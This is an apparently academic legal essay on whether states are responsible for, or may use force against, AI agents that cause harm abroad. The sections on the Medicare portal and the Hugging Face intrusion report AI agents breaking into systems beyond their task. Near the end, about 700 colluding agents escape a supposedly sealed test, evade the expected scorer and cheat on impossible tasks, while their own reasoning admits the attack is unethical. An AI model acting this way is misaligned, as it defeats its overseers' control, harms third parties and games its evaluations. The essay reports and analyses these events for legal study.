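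The harm was small. The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. Accounts of how far the agents went have varied. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Albanese mentions three other websites, including the Institute's, and his deputy, Richard Marles, calls the contact with them "entirely normal". That description seems too generous, because the tabled documents record a failed attempt to access the Institute's non-public data. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that by October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state websites.

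### Complaints to a company

Albanese complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Albanese as expressing "extreme concern" and disappointment at the delay. His department, PM&C, began a rapid review. The review's *Terms of Reference* cover Australian laws and penalties, the security of government networks, and what AI firms should have to report. They do not mention the US government or any breach of international law.

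A parliamentary committee on AI, set up in August, questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, on 6 October. He said the company should have warned Australia much sooner, and agreed that the break-in might never have become known without OpenAI's email. Six days later the committee advised Albanese to place independent experts inside leading AI companies. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee also wanted companies to show security agencies new models early, as a condition of training them in Australia.

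On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not publish the review's findings. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* describes plans for mandatory reporting and a regulator that can impose penalties, with legislation to follow in 2027. Under one recommendation, officials would explore a new crime for companies that develop a harmful AI model and do not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The police had not opened an investigation into OpenAI because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

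Australia does not appear to have accused the United States of breaching international law. Cory Alpert, a former Biden White House official, writes in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* that nobody has suggested Washington ordered the intrusion. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction* (2026), the international lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem treats the intrusion as one of several incidents that have so far involved companies, or companies and governments, rather than relations between states.

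Australia's silence is weak evidence of what the law is, because the United States is Australia's closest military ally, the damage was slight, and a government can complain in private. But the law of attribution also gave Australia a good reason not to make the accusation.

### How a company's act becomes a state's

To hold the United States responsible for the break-in itself, Australia would have had to attribute the agent's conduct to OpenAI and OpenAI's conduct to the US government. Attributing the agent's conduct to OpenAI seems reasonable. In Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*, the New York lawyer Joanna Smykowski doubts that a company can avoid responsibility by saying its AI acted on its own. Attributing OpenAI's conduct to the government is much harder.

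The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility generally do not treat the acts of private people and companies as acts of the state. Otherwise a government would have to answer for every fraud its citizens committed abroad. Four of the exceptions to this rule could matter for an AI company.

- Under Article 4, a state answers for its organs, such as its ministries, armed forces, police and courts.
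- Under Article 5, it answers for bodies outside the government that its law has given public powers, when they are using those powers. One of the Commission's examples is a private security firm that guards prisoners.
- Under Article 8, it answers for people who are in fact acting on its instructions, or under its direction or control.
- Under Article 11, it answers for private conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

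OpenAI is not an organ of the United States, so Article 4 does not apply. Article 5 does not apply either, because selling software to ministries and armies is not an exercise of public power, and neither is looking up another country's health spending.

State B's lawyers would study Article 8 most closely, because AI companies depend on governments for permits, electricity and contracts. The International Court of Justice set a demanding test for control in the Nicaragua case, where it had to decide whether the United States was legally responsible for the contras' crimes. The Court held that Nicaragua had to prove the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the crimes took place. American financing, training, supplies and equipment, and even help in selecting targets, were not enough.

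The Court confirmed this test in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia over the genocide at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men and boys in July 1995. Serbia had given the Bosnian Serb army money and weapons and paid some of its officers. The Court held that a state must control *each operation* in which the violations occur, and that general influence over a group is not enough. Serbia had not directed or controlled the massacre, so it had not committed the genocide.

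The Medicare break-in falls far short of this test. Subsidies for data centres, export licences for chips, or a national plan to win the AI race would involve the US government less in a company's work than it was involved in the contras' war. None of them would show that US officials controlled what the agent did on 19 June.

The control test also has an odd result for escaped AI systems. It depends on whether the state controlled the harmful operation, but nobody controls an escaped system. OpenAI itself learned of the break-in weeks later. The more control a company loses, the weaker the argument that its government controlled the operation through it.

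The test is meant to distinguish a state that uses private people for its own ends from one that fails to restrain them. An accident, even a terrible one, falls in the second category, though State B's lawyers might call this result perverse.

### What would change the answer

A state would, however, answer for a government project, because Article 4 covers a defence ministry and Article 7 keeps the state responsible even when its officials exceed their orders.

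State A could still argue that the software, unlike those officials, is not an organ of the state. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, rejects a similar argument about weapons. In her view, military AI creates no special gap in state responsibility, because the commander who authorises a weapon must still do so lawfully. She suggests that if armies ever field machines that can change their own rules of operation, the law should treat them as agents of the state, much like its organs. This proposal could extend to a system that escaped from a military laboratory, but not to a company's research agent, which no state has fielded.

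State-directed training is a harder case. Suppose State A orders a company to train a particular system, and the system escapes and shuts down hospitals. The training run is State A's act under Article 8, but the shutdowns may not be. The Commission's commentary says that a state that gives lawful instructions to private people does not generally take on the risk that they will carry out those instructions unlawfully. It suggests deciding such cases by asking whether the unlawful act was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it.

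That question would be hard to answer on the Medicare facts if a US agency had commissioned the research on medical spending. The agent broke into the portal to continue the research, so the break-in looks incidental to the task. But the portal had denied it access to the data, and nobody had asked it to get around a denial. A court could reasonably decide either way. It could more easily find that shutting down a hospital went beyond a research task, unless State A had ordered the company to train a system to attack computer networks.

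State A could also turn an accident into its own act afterwards. In November 1979 militants seized the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. In 1980 the International Court of Justice found no sufficient proof that the militants had acted for the Iranian state when they stormed the building, and it held that congratulations from Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's leader, did not change this. At that point Iran was responsible for its own failure to protect the embassy. On 17 November, Khomeini decreed that the hostages would stay until the United States handed over the former Shah. The Court held that this decision, together with the approval of other Iranian authorities, turned the continuing occupation into an act of Iran.

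A government that knows about an escaped system but tries and fails to stop it has not adopted the system's conduct. If it delays for a week because the company is important to its economy, it may be at fault, but delay is not usually adoption. If it decides to leave the system running because the damage abroad suits it, it adopts the conduct, as Khomeini did. An order to the company not to shut the system down would also be the conduct of a state organ under Article 4, so State B would not have to rely on adoption alone.

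Even then, State A might be responsible only for the deaths that followed its decision. Under the Commission's commentary, adoption can apply to earlier events if a state accepts them without qualification, but a government that keeps a system running will rarely announce that it approves of everything the system has done.

### The duty to take care

Even if the accident is not State A's own act, State A may have breached its duty of due diligence. The best-known early case on that duty also involved a private company, whose smelter at Trail, British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide across the border and damaged crops and trees in the US state of Washington. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state may permit the use of its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury.

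The tribunal described Canada's duty as seeing that the smelter's conduct complied with Canada's obligations, though it also called Canada responsible for that "conduct", which sounds like attribution. Canada had already accepted liability by treaty for earlier damage, so the tribunal had less need to explain precisely why a state should pay for a company's smoke. It awarded compensation and imposed controls on the smelter.

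The Corfu Channel case is closer to the law on force. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The Court said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

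Albania denied knowing about the mines, and the Court would not presume that it knew merely because they were in its waters. But the Court let Britain rely more freely on indirect evidence, since a victim state often cannot investigate on another state's territory. State B would want the same allowance, because the best evidence about an escaped system would probably be in the company's records in State A.

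In its 2025 climate opinion, the Court said that a state may be responsible under this duty if it fails to exercise due diligence in regulating the emissions of private actors under its jurisdiction. The wrongful act is the state's own failure to regulate, so the private actor's conduct doesn't have to be attributed to the state. The care required depends on the seriousness of the risk, the available science and the state's means, and it can include assessing risks and consulting the states they threaten.

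Australia would have had a better argument here than under the rules of attribution, but still not a good one. The duty concerns serious or significant harm, and looking at aggregate statistics falls well short of that. It is also unclear what the US government could have known in June. The Hugging Face intrusion had not happened yet, and although OpenAI agents had taken over a German website that spring, the public did not hear about it until September.

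States also disagree on whether they owe a binding duty of due diligence over computer networks. Britain and Israel have doubted that such a duty exists. Australia said in 2017 that a state should take reasonable steps to end an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory if it knows of the act and is able to stop it. Read literally, that would not cover a company's accident, because a company's conduct is not an internationally wrongful act unless it is attributable to a state.

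A host state will find it harder to claim it did not know. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. According to The Standard, both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to report a breach by their agents. A government that leaves this choice to the companies may not know that a system has escaped. But in the Bosnian case the Court held that the duty to prevent genocide arises as soon as a state learns of a serious risk, or should normally have learned of it. If the same applies to AI, a government could be at fault for never having asked the companies.

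States can also agree to stricter rules. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a space object, or whose territory is used for the launch, must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, whether or not the state was careless. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed compensation, and the Soviet Union eventually paid three million Canadian dollars. No comparable treaty covers AI.

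### From carelessness to armed attack

State B might argue that carelessness can be gross enough to amount to an armed attack. It would point out that State A knew of the danger, could have stopped it and did nothing, and that as many people died as in a war.

The Corfu Channel case counts heavily against the argument. The danger there came from real weapons, naval mines that killed people, and the Court held that Albania must have known about them. Yet it treated the matter as a failure to warn, for which Albania owed compensation. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy had swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent. Britain defended the sweep as a way of securing evidence and as self-help. The Court held that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, although it accepted Albania's own failures as an extenuating circumstance. If Albania's negligence did not entitle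 Britain to clear mines from Albanian waters, similar negligence by State A can hardly entitle State B to bomb buildings on State A's territory.

The best text for State B is probably the *Definition of Aggression*, adopted by the UN General Assembly in 1974, which the Court used in the Nicaragua case to explain what an armed attack is. Article 3(g) covers a state's sending of armed bands, groups, irregulars or mercenaries to carry out grave acts of armed force against another state, "or its substantial involvement therein". State B could argue that a government was substantially involved if it licensed the company, subsidised its electricity and ignored the warnings.

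Lawyers disagree about what "therein" refers to. It may mean involvement in *sending* the fighters, so that a state which helps plan and dispatch a raid cannot escape responsibility because an ally gave the order. Or it may mean involvement in the fighting itself, which would include a state that commands or supplies a group it never sent. Judge Schwebel relied on the phrase in his dissent. The majority's refusal to count weapons and logistical support as an armed attack fits the first, narrower reading better.

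The provision does not cover State B's case on either reading. It requires an armed group that uses force against another state, and a company testing a product is not one. It also requires the state to be involved in what the group does, and a regulator's failure to inspect a data centre it should have inspected is not involvement.

Under Article 3(f) of the definition, a state also commits aggression if it places its territory at the disposal of another *state* and allows that state to use it for aggression against a third. The drafters therefore treated such permission as a form of aggression, but they did not extend the rule to a government that lets private people use its territory, let alone to one that fails to supervise them.

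The General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations between states goes further in one respect. It says states must not acquiesce in organised activities on their territory that are directed towards terrorist acts or civil strife in another state, when those acts involve a threat or use of force. The declaration places this duty under the ban on force, so a state that does nothing about a terrorist camp may break Article 2(4) even if it sends nobody abroad. But the activities must be *directed towards* the violence, which rules out the company in the standing example, and the declaration does not call acquiescence an armed attack.

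Some governments claim that a victim may strike a private group on the territory of a state that is unwilling or unable to stop the group. That claim is disputed, and it applies only if the group is the attacker. It does not make the host state's failure to stop the group an attack by the host state.

### The same facts with thousands dead

In a hypothetical version of 19 June with one fact changed, the agent begins shutting down hospital systems across Australia when the portal refuses it data, and thousands of patients die. OpenAI has still asked only for research on medical spending, and nobody in Washington knows the agent exists.

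The harm would now be grave enough for an armed attack, if it were an attack, and easily serious enough to trigger the US government's duty of due diligence. As soon as the US government learned what was happening, it would have to make the company stop the system, if it could, and share what it knew with Australia. Kwon said that OpenAI had delayed its warning because it wanted to understand more of the facts. A government that allowed such a delay while patients were dying would have trouble showing that it had taken reasonable care.

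However, the deaths would not make the agent's conduct attributable to the United States. In the Bosnian case the Court said that the rules of attribution do not vary with the nature of the wrongful act, unless states have clearly agreed on a special rule. It said this about genocide, so it is hard to imagine an AI accident grave enough to be an exception. The Court did not treat Serbia as having committed the genocide, even though it found that Serbia had broken its separate duty to prevent it.

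The deaths would not change what the United States knew beforehand. Warnings look clearer after a disaster, but a court would have to ask what a careful government would have done with the information available in early June. Australia might also struggle to get compensation for a failure of care. The International Court of Justice awarded Bosnia no money for Serbia's failure to prevent the genocide, because Bosnia had not shown that Serbia could have averted it. Australia would likewise need evidence that better American regulation would have kept the agent out of its hospitals.

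The biggest change would be in how the accident looked to the Australian government. Alpert observes that Australia would have assumed the act was deliberate if the agent had come from a Russian or Chinese organisation. The government had weeks to investigate the actual break-in, but leaders facing a worse one might have minutes, and he warns that they could mistake an accident for an attack. They would know at once that hospitals were failing, but evidence that nobody had ordered the break-in might take days to arrive from California.

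The host government could shorten that wait by announcing what had gone wrong and inviting Australian investigators in. It would also have to decide quickly, knowing about the deaths, whether to order the company to switch the system off. If it could give that order but told the company to carry on instead, the deaths that followed could become its own act, as the detention of the hostages became Iran's.

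## Al-Qaeda and Islamic State: attackers that are not states

State B could argue for bombing the data centre even if it accepts that State A has attacked nobody, by claiming that the attacker is a person or group inside State A. Lawyers call such an attacker a non-state actor if no state is legally responsible for its conduct. Since 2001, many governments have claimed self-defence against non-state actors, mostly terrorist groups, in states that had not attacked them.

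### Before and after 11 September 2001

The claim is older. Terranova, in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (2023), cites its use by South Africa against Namibian fighters in Zambia in 1980, by Israel in Lebanon in 1981 and by Turkey in northern Iraq in 1996. Other governments often rejected it. When Israel bombed the headquarters of the Palestine Liberation Organization in Tunisia in 1985, the Security Council condemned the raid as armed aggression by fourteen votes to none, with the United States abstaining.

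Attitudes changed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when al-Qaeda, a group based in Afghanistan, killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States with hijacked airliners. The next day the Security Council adopted Resolution 1368. It condemned the attacks as a threat to international peace and security and, in the preamble, recognised the inherent right of individual or collective self-defence. On 28 September, in Resolution 1373, the Council reaffirmed that right and ordered all states to deny terrorists money and refuge.

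Neither resolution contains a finding that an "armed attack" had occurred or names a state as the attacker. Supporters of a wider right argue that the Council would have had little reason to mention self-defence if only an attack by a state could trigger it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because governments that supported the war could have thought they were supporting self-defence against a regime that sheltered the attackers. When the United States reported its military action to the Council on 7 October, it stressed that Afghanistan's Taliban government had let al-Qaeda use the country as a base, and it then fought the Taliban as well as al-Qaeda.

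### What the Court said and left open

The International Court of Justice seemed to reject the wider reading in 2004, in an advisory opinion requested by the UN General Assembly on the barrier Israel was building in the occupied West Bank. Israel had defended the barrier as self-defence against terrorism, citing both resolutions. In paragraph 139 the Court described Article 51 as recognising self-defence "in the case of armed attack by one State against another State". Israel did not claim that a foreign state was responsible for the attacks, so the Court concluded that Article 51 had no relevance.

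But the judges also reasoned that Israel controlled the territory from which the attacks came, which made its situation different from the one the Council had faced in 2001. If the Court had thought that only states can commit armed attacks, it would not have needed this distinction. An article in JUSTICE (2025), a magazine published by an association of Jewish lawyers, calls the paragraph ambiguous and argues that a customary right of self-defence against non-state actors has emerged since. The article defends Israel's position, but it is right that the paragraph is ambiguous.

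Two judges criticised the paragraph at the time. Rosalyn Higgins, the British judge, found it "unpersuasive", as JUSTICE records, and could not see why an occupying power should lose the right to defend its own civilians at home. The Dutch judge, Pieter Kooijmans, agreed with the Court that the Israeli claim failed, because the attacks came from territory Israel controlled. But in his separate opinion he regretted that the Court had not addressed what was new in the 2001 resolutions, which recognise self-defence without mentioning an attack by a state.

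The Court had another opportunity to address the question in December 2005. Uganda had sent troops deep into the Democratic Republic of the Congo and claimed to be defending itself against rebels based there, mainly the Allied Democratic Forces. In paragraph 146 the Court found no satisfactory proof that the Congolese government had been involved in the rebels' attacks, so the attacks, even taken together, were not attributable to Congo. In paragraph 147 it held that Uganda had no right of self-defence *against Congo*, and said it did not need to decide whether, and on what conditions, the law allows self-defence against large-scale attacks by irregular forces.

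Judge Kooijmans thought the Court should have decided whether a state can invoke self-defence against attackers that are not states. In his opinion in the Congo case, he argued that if an attack by irregular fighters would have counted as an armed attack had regular soldiers carried it out, nothing in Article 51 prevents the victim from defending itself. He thought it would be unreasonable to deny the right merely because the attacker was not a state. Judge Bruno Simma agreed. He accepted that the restrictive reading had long prevailed, but thought the Court urgently needed to reconsider it in light of recent practice, including the two resolutions.

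The text of Article 51 supports their view, since it does not say who must carry out the attack. Their view would also help State B more than anything in the Nicaragua judgment, under which a raid comparable to one by regular soldiers could be an armed attack only if a state had sent the fighters. Kooijmans keeps the comparison with regular soldiers but does not require that a state sent the fighters. However, he was writing about armed men who crossed a border to kill people, and he still asked whether what they did was an armed attack.

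### The unwilling or unable test

Even if a group can commit an armed attack, a forceful response would usually take place on the territory of a state that has attacked nobody and objects to it. Some governments hold that the victim may use force there without the host state's consent if the host is "unwilling or unable" to stop the group.

*Unwilling or Unable*, by the American lawyer Ashley Deeks (2012), gives the fullest account of how this should work. It traces the idea to the old law of neutrality, which let a country at war act against enemy forces on neutral soil if the neutral state did not stop them from using it. Deeks found that states had long invoked the idea without explaining it. She drew a set of factors from 39 cases over nearly two centuries, which can be put in roughly this order.

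1. A non-state group commits an armed attack on the victim state from abroad and is ready to attack again.
2. The victim decides that it needs force to stop the group.
3. It tries to get the host state's consent, or at least its cooperation. If the host consents, the test is unnecessary.
4. Otherwise it asks the host to deal with the group and gives it time to do so, unless asking would be useless or would endanger the operation.
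5. It makes a reasonable assessment of the host's control over the area and its capacity to act, of whatever measures the host proposes, and of how the host has behaved in the past.
6. If the host is unwilling or unable, the victim may use necessary and proportionate force against the group.

The seriousness of the threat affects every step. A victim that expects several more attacks within a week can reasonably demand more of the host than one that expects another in a year.

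The best-known use of the test is a letter that the United States sent to the UN on 23 September 2014, as it began bombing Islamic State in Syria. Iraq had been attacked and had asked for help, so the United States mainly claimed collective self-defence. In the letter, as Terranova quotes it, the United States argued that states must be able to defend themselves against a group if its host government is "unwilling or unable to prevent the use of its territory" for attacks. It added that the Syrian regime had shown that it "cannot and will not confront these safe havens effectively itself".

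The letter is strong on Deeks's first step, because Islamic State had seized Iraqi cities and killed thousands of people. The case for "unable" is strong too, since Syria had lost control of much of its territory. "Unwilling" is harder to justify, because Syria was fighting the group and its foreign minister had offered in August to cooperate with other countries against terrorism. He had also warned that strikes without Syria's agreement would be aggression. The United States told Syria's UN ambassador that the strikes were coming but did not ask permission. It had political reasons for keeping its distance from a government that was bombing its own people.

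Belgium later gave a narrower justification, telling the Security Council in 2016 that Islamic State occupied a part of Syria that the Syrian government did not effectively control. It said this "exceptional situation" allowed the states that Islamic State had attacked to act there. This argument would be of little use against State A, whose government presumably still controls the area around the data centre.

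### Who accepts it

*Which States Support the 'Unwilling and Unable' Test?* (Chachko and Deeks, 2016) gives the most detailed count of governments' positions. The table's categories follow Terranova's account of that paper, and its list of objectors comes from her description of the debate over Syria.

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Express endorsement | Australia, Britain, Canada, Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Netherlands, Russia, Turkey, United States |
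| Implied endorsement | Belgium, Iran, South Africa |
| Ambiguous | Colombia, Denmark, Egypt, Ethiopia, France, India, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Norway, Portugal, Rwanda, Uganda, members of the Gulf Cooperation Council |
| Objection | Cuba, Ecuador, Syria, Venezuela |

Only thirteen of the UN's 193 members are listed as supporting the "unwilling or unable" test, and some of those are doubtful. Russia used the test in 2002 to justify pursuing Chechen rebels into Georgia, but in 2014 it told the Security Council that operations against Islamic State needed the consent of the governments concerned or the Council's approval. South Africa's best-known claim dates from the apartheid era. The list of objectors is too short. Opinio Juris' *The Seemingly Inexorable March of “Unwilling or Unable” Through the Academy* (2015) complains that supporters of the test ignore the position of the Arab League,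 which has 22 members. It also quotes Deeks's admission that she had found no case in which states clearly said they followed the test out of a sense of legal obligation, which customary law requires.

Latin American governments have been among the most persistent critics. In 2008 Colombia bombed a camp of the FARC, a Colombian rebel group, just inside Ecuador and killed its second-in-command. The Organization of American States condemned the raid. Venezuela, Ecuador and Cuba later sided with Syria, and Cuba accused the United States and its NATO allies of manipulating the Charter. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 states, has repeatedly said that Article 51 is restrictive and that nobody should rewrite or reinterpret it.

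History helps explain their suspicion. Several of the incidents from which Deeks builds her factors are American raids into Mexico, including the 1916 expedition against the revolutionary Pancho Villa, which Mexico's leader denounced as an incursion without his country's consent. A Mexican lawyer might reasonably object to treating that invasion as a precedent. Deeks concedes that her factors lean towards states with the power to use force abroad, because she drew them largely from what those states said in their own defence.

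In a paper on Article 51 submitted to the UN, Mexico also argues that other states' silence neither shows acceptance nor creates customary law. Its reason is that the Security Council's procedure for handling reports of self-defence is so opaque that most states have no real chance to respond. This is a good objection, because claims that the test is gaining acceptance rely heavily on how few states protest. When governments discussed the subject at an informal Council meeting in February 2021, their positions were "all over the map", according to Just Security's *unwilling or unable* page.

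A more recent case suggests that the disagreement continues. On 9 September 2025 Israel bombed a building in Doha, Qatar, to kill leaders of Hamas. The next day Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told Qatar and other countries that harbour terrorists to expel them or bring them to justice, "because if you don't, we will". His argument is close to the "unwilling" half of the test. All fifteen members of the Security Council, including the United States, condemned the strikes in a statement that did not name Israel. But Qatar was mediating between Israel and Hamas at the time, so the Council may have objected to the target more than to the legal theory.

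Supporters of the "unwilling or unable" test have one argument that does not depend on how many states accept it. Ruys (2019), in a presentation to military lawyers, asked what would balance the interests of the victim state and the host state if states accepted self-defence against groups but rejected the test. Without it, a victim state might claim the right to strike a group wherever it found one, even if local police were about to arrest its members. The test at least sets a limit, though critics can reply that requiring the host's consent or a Security Council decision would be a better one.

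The test also does not settle what rights the host state keeps. Just Security reports that critics have long asked what happens to the host's right not to be bombed, and to its right of self-defence against the state that bombs it. If the host's conduct was lawful, it is not clear why it should have to accept the strike.

### The test cannot supply the attack

For AI, the order of Deeks's steps matters more than any single step. She first assumes that the group has already committed an armed attack so grave that everyone would agree it gave rise to self-defence. She then applies the test as part of the requirement of necessity, where the host's unwillingness or inability helps to determine only whether the victim needs to use force in that country.

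The Court reasoned in the same order in the Congo case. It found that the preconditions for self-defence against Congo were missing, so it saw no need to consider whether Uganda's action had been necessary or proportionate. It did observe that seizing airports and towns hundreds of kilometres from the Ugandan border seemed neither necessary nor proportionate.

A state's failure to deal with a danger on its territory does not make that danger an armed attack. Brunnée and Toope (2018) point out in *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors* that a state which failed to stop others from using its territory to injure a neighbour was once liable only to countermeasures short of force. The "unable or unwilling" test makes a similar failure part of a case for war, but only if there is already an armed attack by the group. If a dam in State A is about to burst, and State A cannot repair it and will not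 accept help, State A is both unable and unwilling to protect the towns downstream in State B, but the danger from the dam is still not an armed attack.

President Trump made this mistake in his September 2025 letter to Congress about the first strike on an alleged drug boat. He cited the "inability or unwillingness of some states in the region" to deal with a threat coming from their territories, and concluded that the United States had to use force in self-defence. This is about as clear an invocation of the test as any government has made recently, but it was odd because the boat was at sea, where no host state's consent was at issue. And however little those states had done about the cartels, their failure could not make selling drugs an armed attack.

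### Terranova's proposal for AI

Terranova is one of the few writers to have applied the test to AI. She expects terrorist groups to acquire AI weapons, such as swarms of drones that pick out crowds, faster than most governments acquire defences against them. The poorest countries would be the least able to stop such a group on their territory, so under the current test they would be the most likely to have their sovereignty violated, through no fault of their own.

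Her main proposal is to drop "unable" from the test, preferably for all threats, not only those involving AI. A victim could then use force without consent only if the host was unwilling, which she defines as refusing both to deal with the threat on its own and to accept help. The host could choose which kinds of help to accept, admitting technicians but not troops, for example, as long as the help it accepted could reasonably be expected to defeat the threat.

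If states will not give up the "unable" test, she proposes that they show they are *more* able than the host state. The victim state would describe in its letter to the Security Council how each state had dealt with earlier threats and what resources each had. Political pressure would encourage states to follow this norm, but it would not be a strict condition, and the victim would still make the final decision. She also recommends international export controls on AI that groups could use as a weapon, and more investment in defences.

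Terranova's main proposal would let a victim that has worked with the host take further action without the host's approval if it decides that the help the host permits is not enough. This is a weakness, because the victim could again claim that the host is "unable" by declaring the help inadequate. But it would first have to offer help and try to cooperate, which would be an improvement on the American letter about Syria.

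None of this makes an AI accident an armed attack, and Terranova does not claim that it does. In her examples, a terrorist group uses AI as a weapon. She concentrates on physical attacks, leaves the definition of an armed attack outside the article's scope, and uses the term only for attacks that most states already agree would justify self-defence. Her work therefore does not support a government that cites it to justify bombing a company's data centre.

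### The escaped system at stage 2

The escaped system has harmed nobody at stage 2, so there has been no armed attack and the test does not yet apply. To see what the test would add, suppose State B somehow persuades other governments that an armed attack is imminent and that software can be the attacker.

State B would then have to apply the test separately to every state where it wanted to use force. If another state refused to shut down its servers, that would not justify bombing State A. Suppose too that the escaped copies still depend on computers in the original data centre, so that destroying it would help.

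In one version, State A *cannot* stop the system. It has sent in the police and the company's engineers, but the system keeps restoring itself. On Deeks's account, State A is unable, and State B may act if State A also refuses consent. But a government trying this hard would probably welcome foreign engineers, and if it agreed to a joint operation, State B would not need the test. On Terranova's main proposal, State B could not use force while State A was accepting adequate help. Under her fallback, State B would have to explain why its bombs would work better than the efforts of the people who built the system and have full access to the building, particularly when State A could cut the power or demolish the building itself.

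Terranova's concern for poor countries applies more directly to the other servers. A small state might not know that a rented computer on its territory was running part of the system, and might have nobody who could remove it. State B would do better to tell such a state where the computer is and send a technician than to declare the state unable to act.

In another version, State A *will not* stop the system, perhaps because the company is valuable or because the government hopes to regain control of a useful machine. State A then fails both forms of the test, which gives State B its strongest case on necessity. State A may also be in breach of its duty of due diligence. But if State B had not been allowed to assume an attack, State A's refusal would give it no right to use force. For comparison, in 1999, after al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies, the Security Council demanded that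 the Taliban hand over al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden. When they refused, the Council imposed sanctions but did not treat the refusal as an armed attack.

The hardest case is when State A disputes that there is any danger. Its experts say the copies are harmless fragments of a research program, while State B's intelligence service says they are preparing to attack power grids. State A is able to act but sees nothing to act against. Whether that makes it "unwilling" depends on who is right about the danger, and the test provides no way to decide that.

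Deeks accepts that the facts will often be disputed. She suggests that the right standard might be something like "clear and convincing evidence", perhaps varying with the seriousness of the threat, but does not develop the point. Until the Security Council acts, the victim state judges the evidence for itself. With terrorist groups, states usually argue about where the group is or who is helping it, because its past killings have already shown that it is dangerous. At stage 2 nobody has died, and State B's evidence would consist largely of predictions about software that State A's engineers may understand better than State B does.

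In August 1998, thirteen days after the embassy bombings, the United States destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, claiming that the factory was linked to bin Laden and helping to make chemical weapons. The main public evidence was a soil sample that American agents had collected in secret. Sudan denied the accusation and asked the Security Council to send investigators, but the Council sent none. Many people, including some American officials, later doubted that the factory had made anything except medicine.

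If State A invited State B's engineers to examine the system, State B could hardly call it unwilling on either version of the test, and the engineers might settle whether the system is dangerous. If State A refused, perhaps to protect the company's trade secrets, State B would have grounds for suspicion but would still have to prove that the danger existed.

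## The Hugging Face intrusion: whether software can be an attacker

Al-Qaeda and Islamic State were non-state actors made up of people. At stage 3 of the standing example, no person is attacking the hospitals, so State B can rely on the law on non-state actors only if the software itself can be the attacker. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents at OpenAI worked together for days to break into another company's computers without any human telling them to.

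A lawyer could describe such a system as an instrument of whoever deployed it, as an agent acting on its own, or as a hazard like a fire. State B would have different rights under each description.

### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the tests in what it believed was a sealed environment, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI writes in its technical report of August 2026 that agents began reaching the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data. They downloaded four private collections of code and gained access to some internal data. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day.

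OpenAI then let three outside researchers study the incident, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

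Many of the hundreds of agents that broke into Hugging Face had tasks that a flaw in the test made impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but expected an automatic scorer to read the record of their work and disqualify them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seemed mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents expected.

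The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they thought it would help the others' research into cheating. At least one agent refused to take part and called the activity malicious, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on the online forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*.

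The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI. The company chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. They had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They warn that these agents may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were. This matters because coordination is the main reason for comparing the attackers to an armed group.

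### The software as an instrument

Katie Johnston, in International Law Studies, treats AI as a means by which humans decide to use force, or as a source of reasons for those decisions. If a government launches a system that chooses targets and fires at them, it has used force, just as if it had fired a missile. Lewis, in a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022), argues that international law presupposes that its legal agents are human. Anyone who uses AI in war must therefore use it in a way that humans can understand and attribute to someone.

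The merit of this view is that nobody can escape responsibility by blaming a machine. Hugging Face's head, Clément Delangue, seems to share it, since he wanted a way to hold companies accountable for such attacks, although he did not plan to sue. American law may not provide one yet. According to The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil has written that OpenAI would be liable if an employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees gaps in liability, especially for the developers of AI models.

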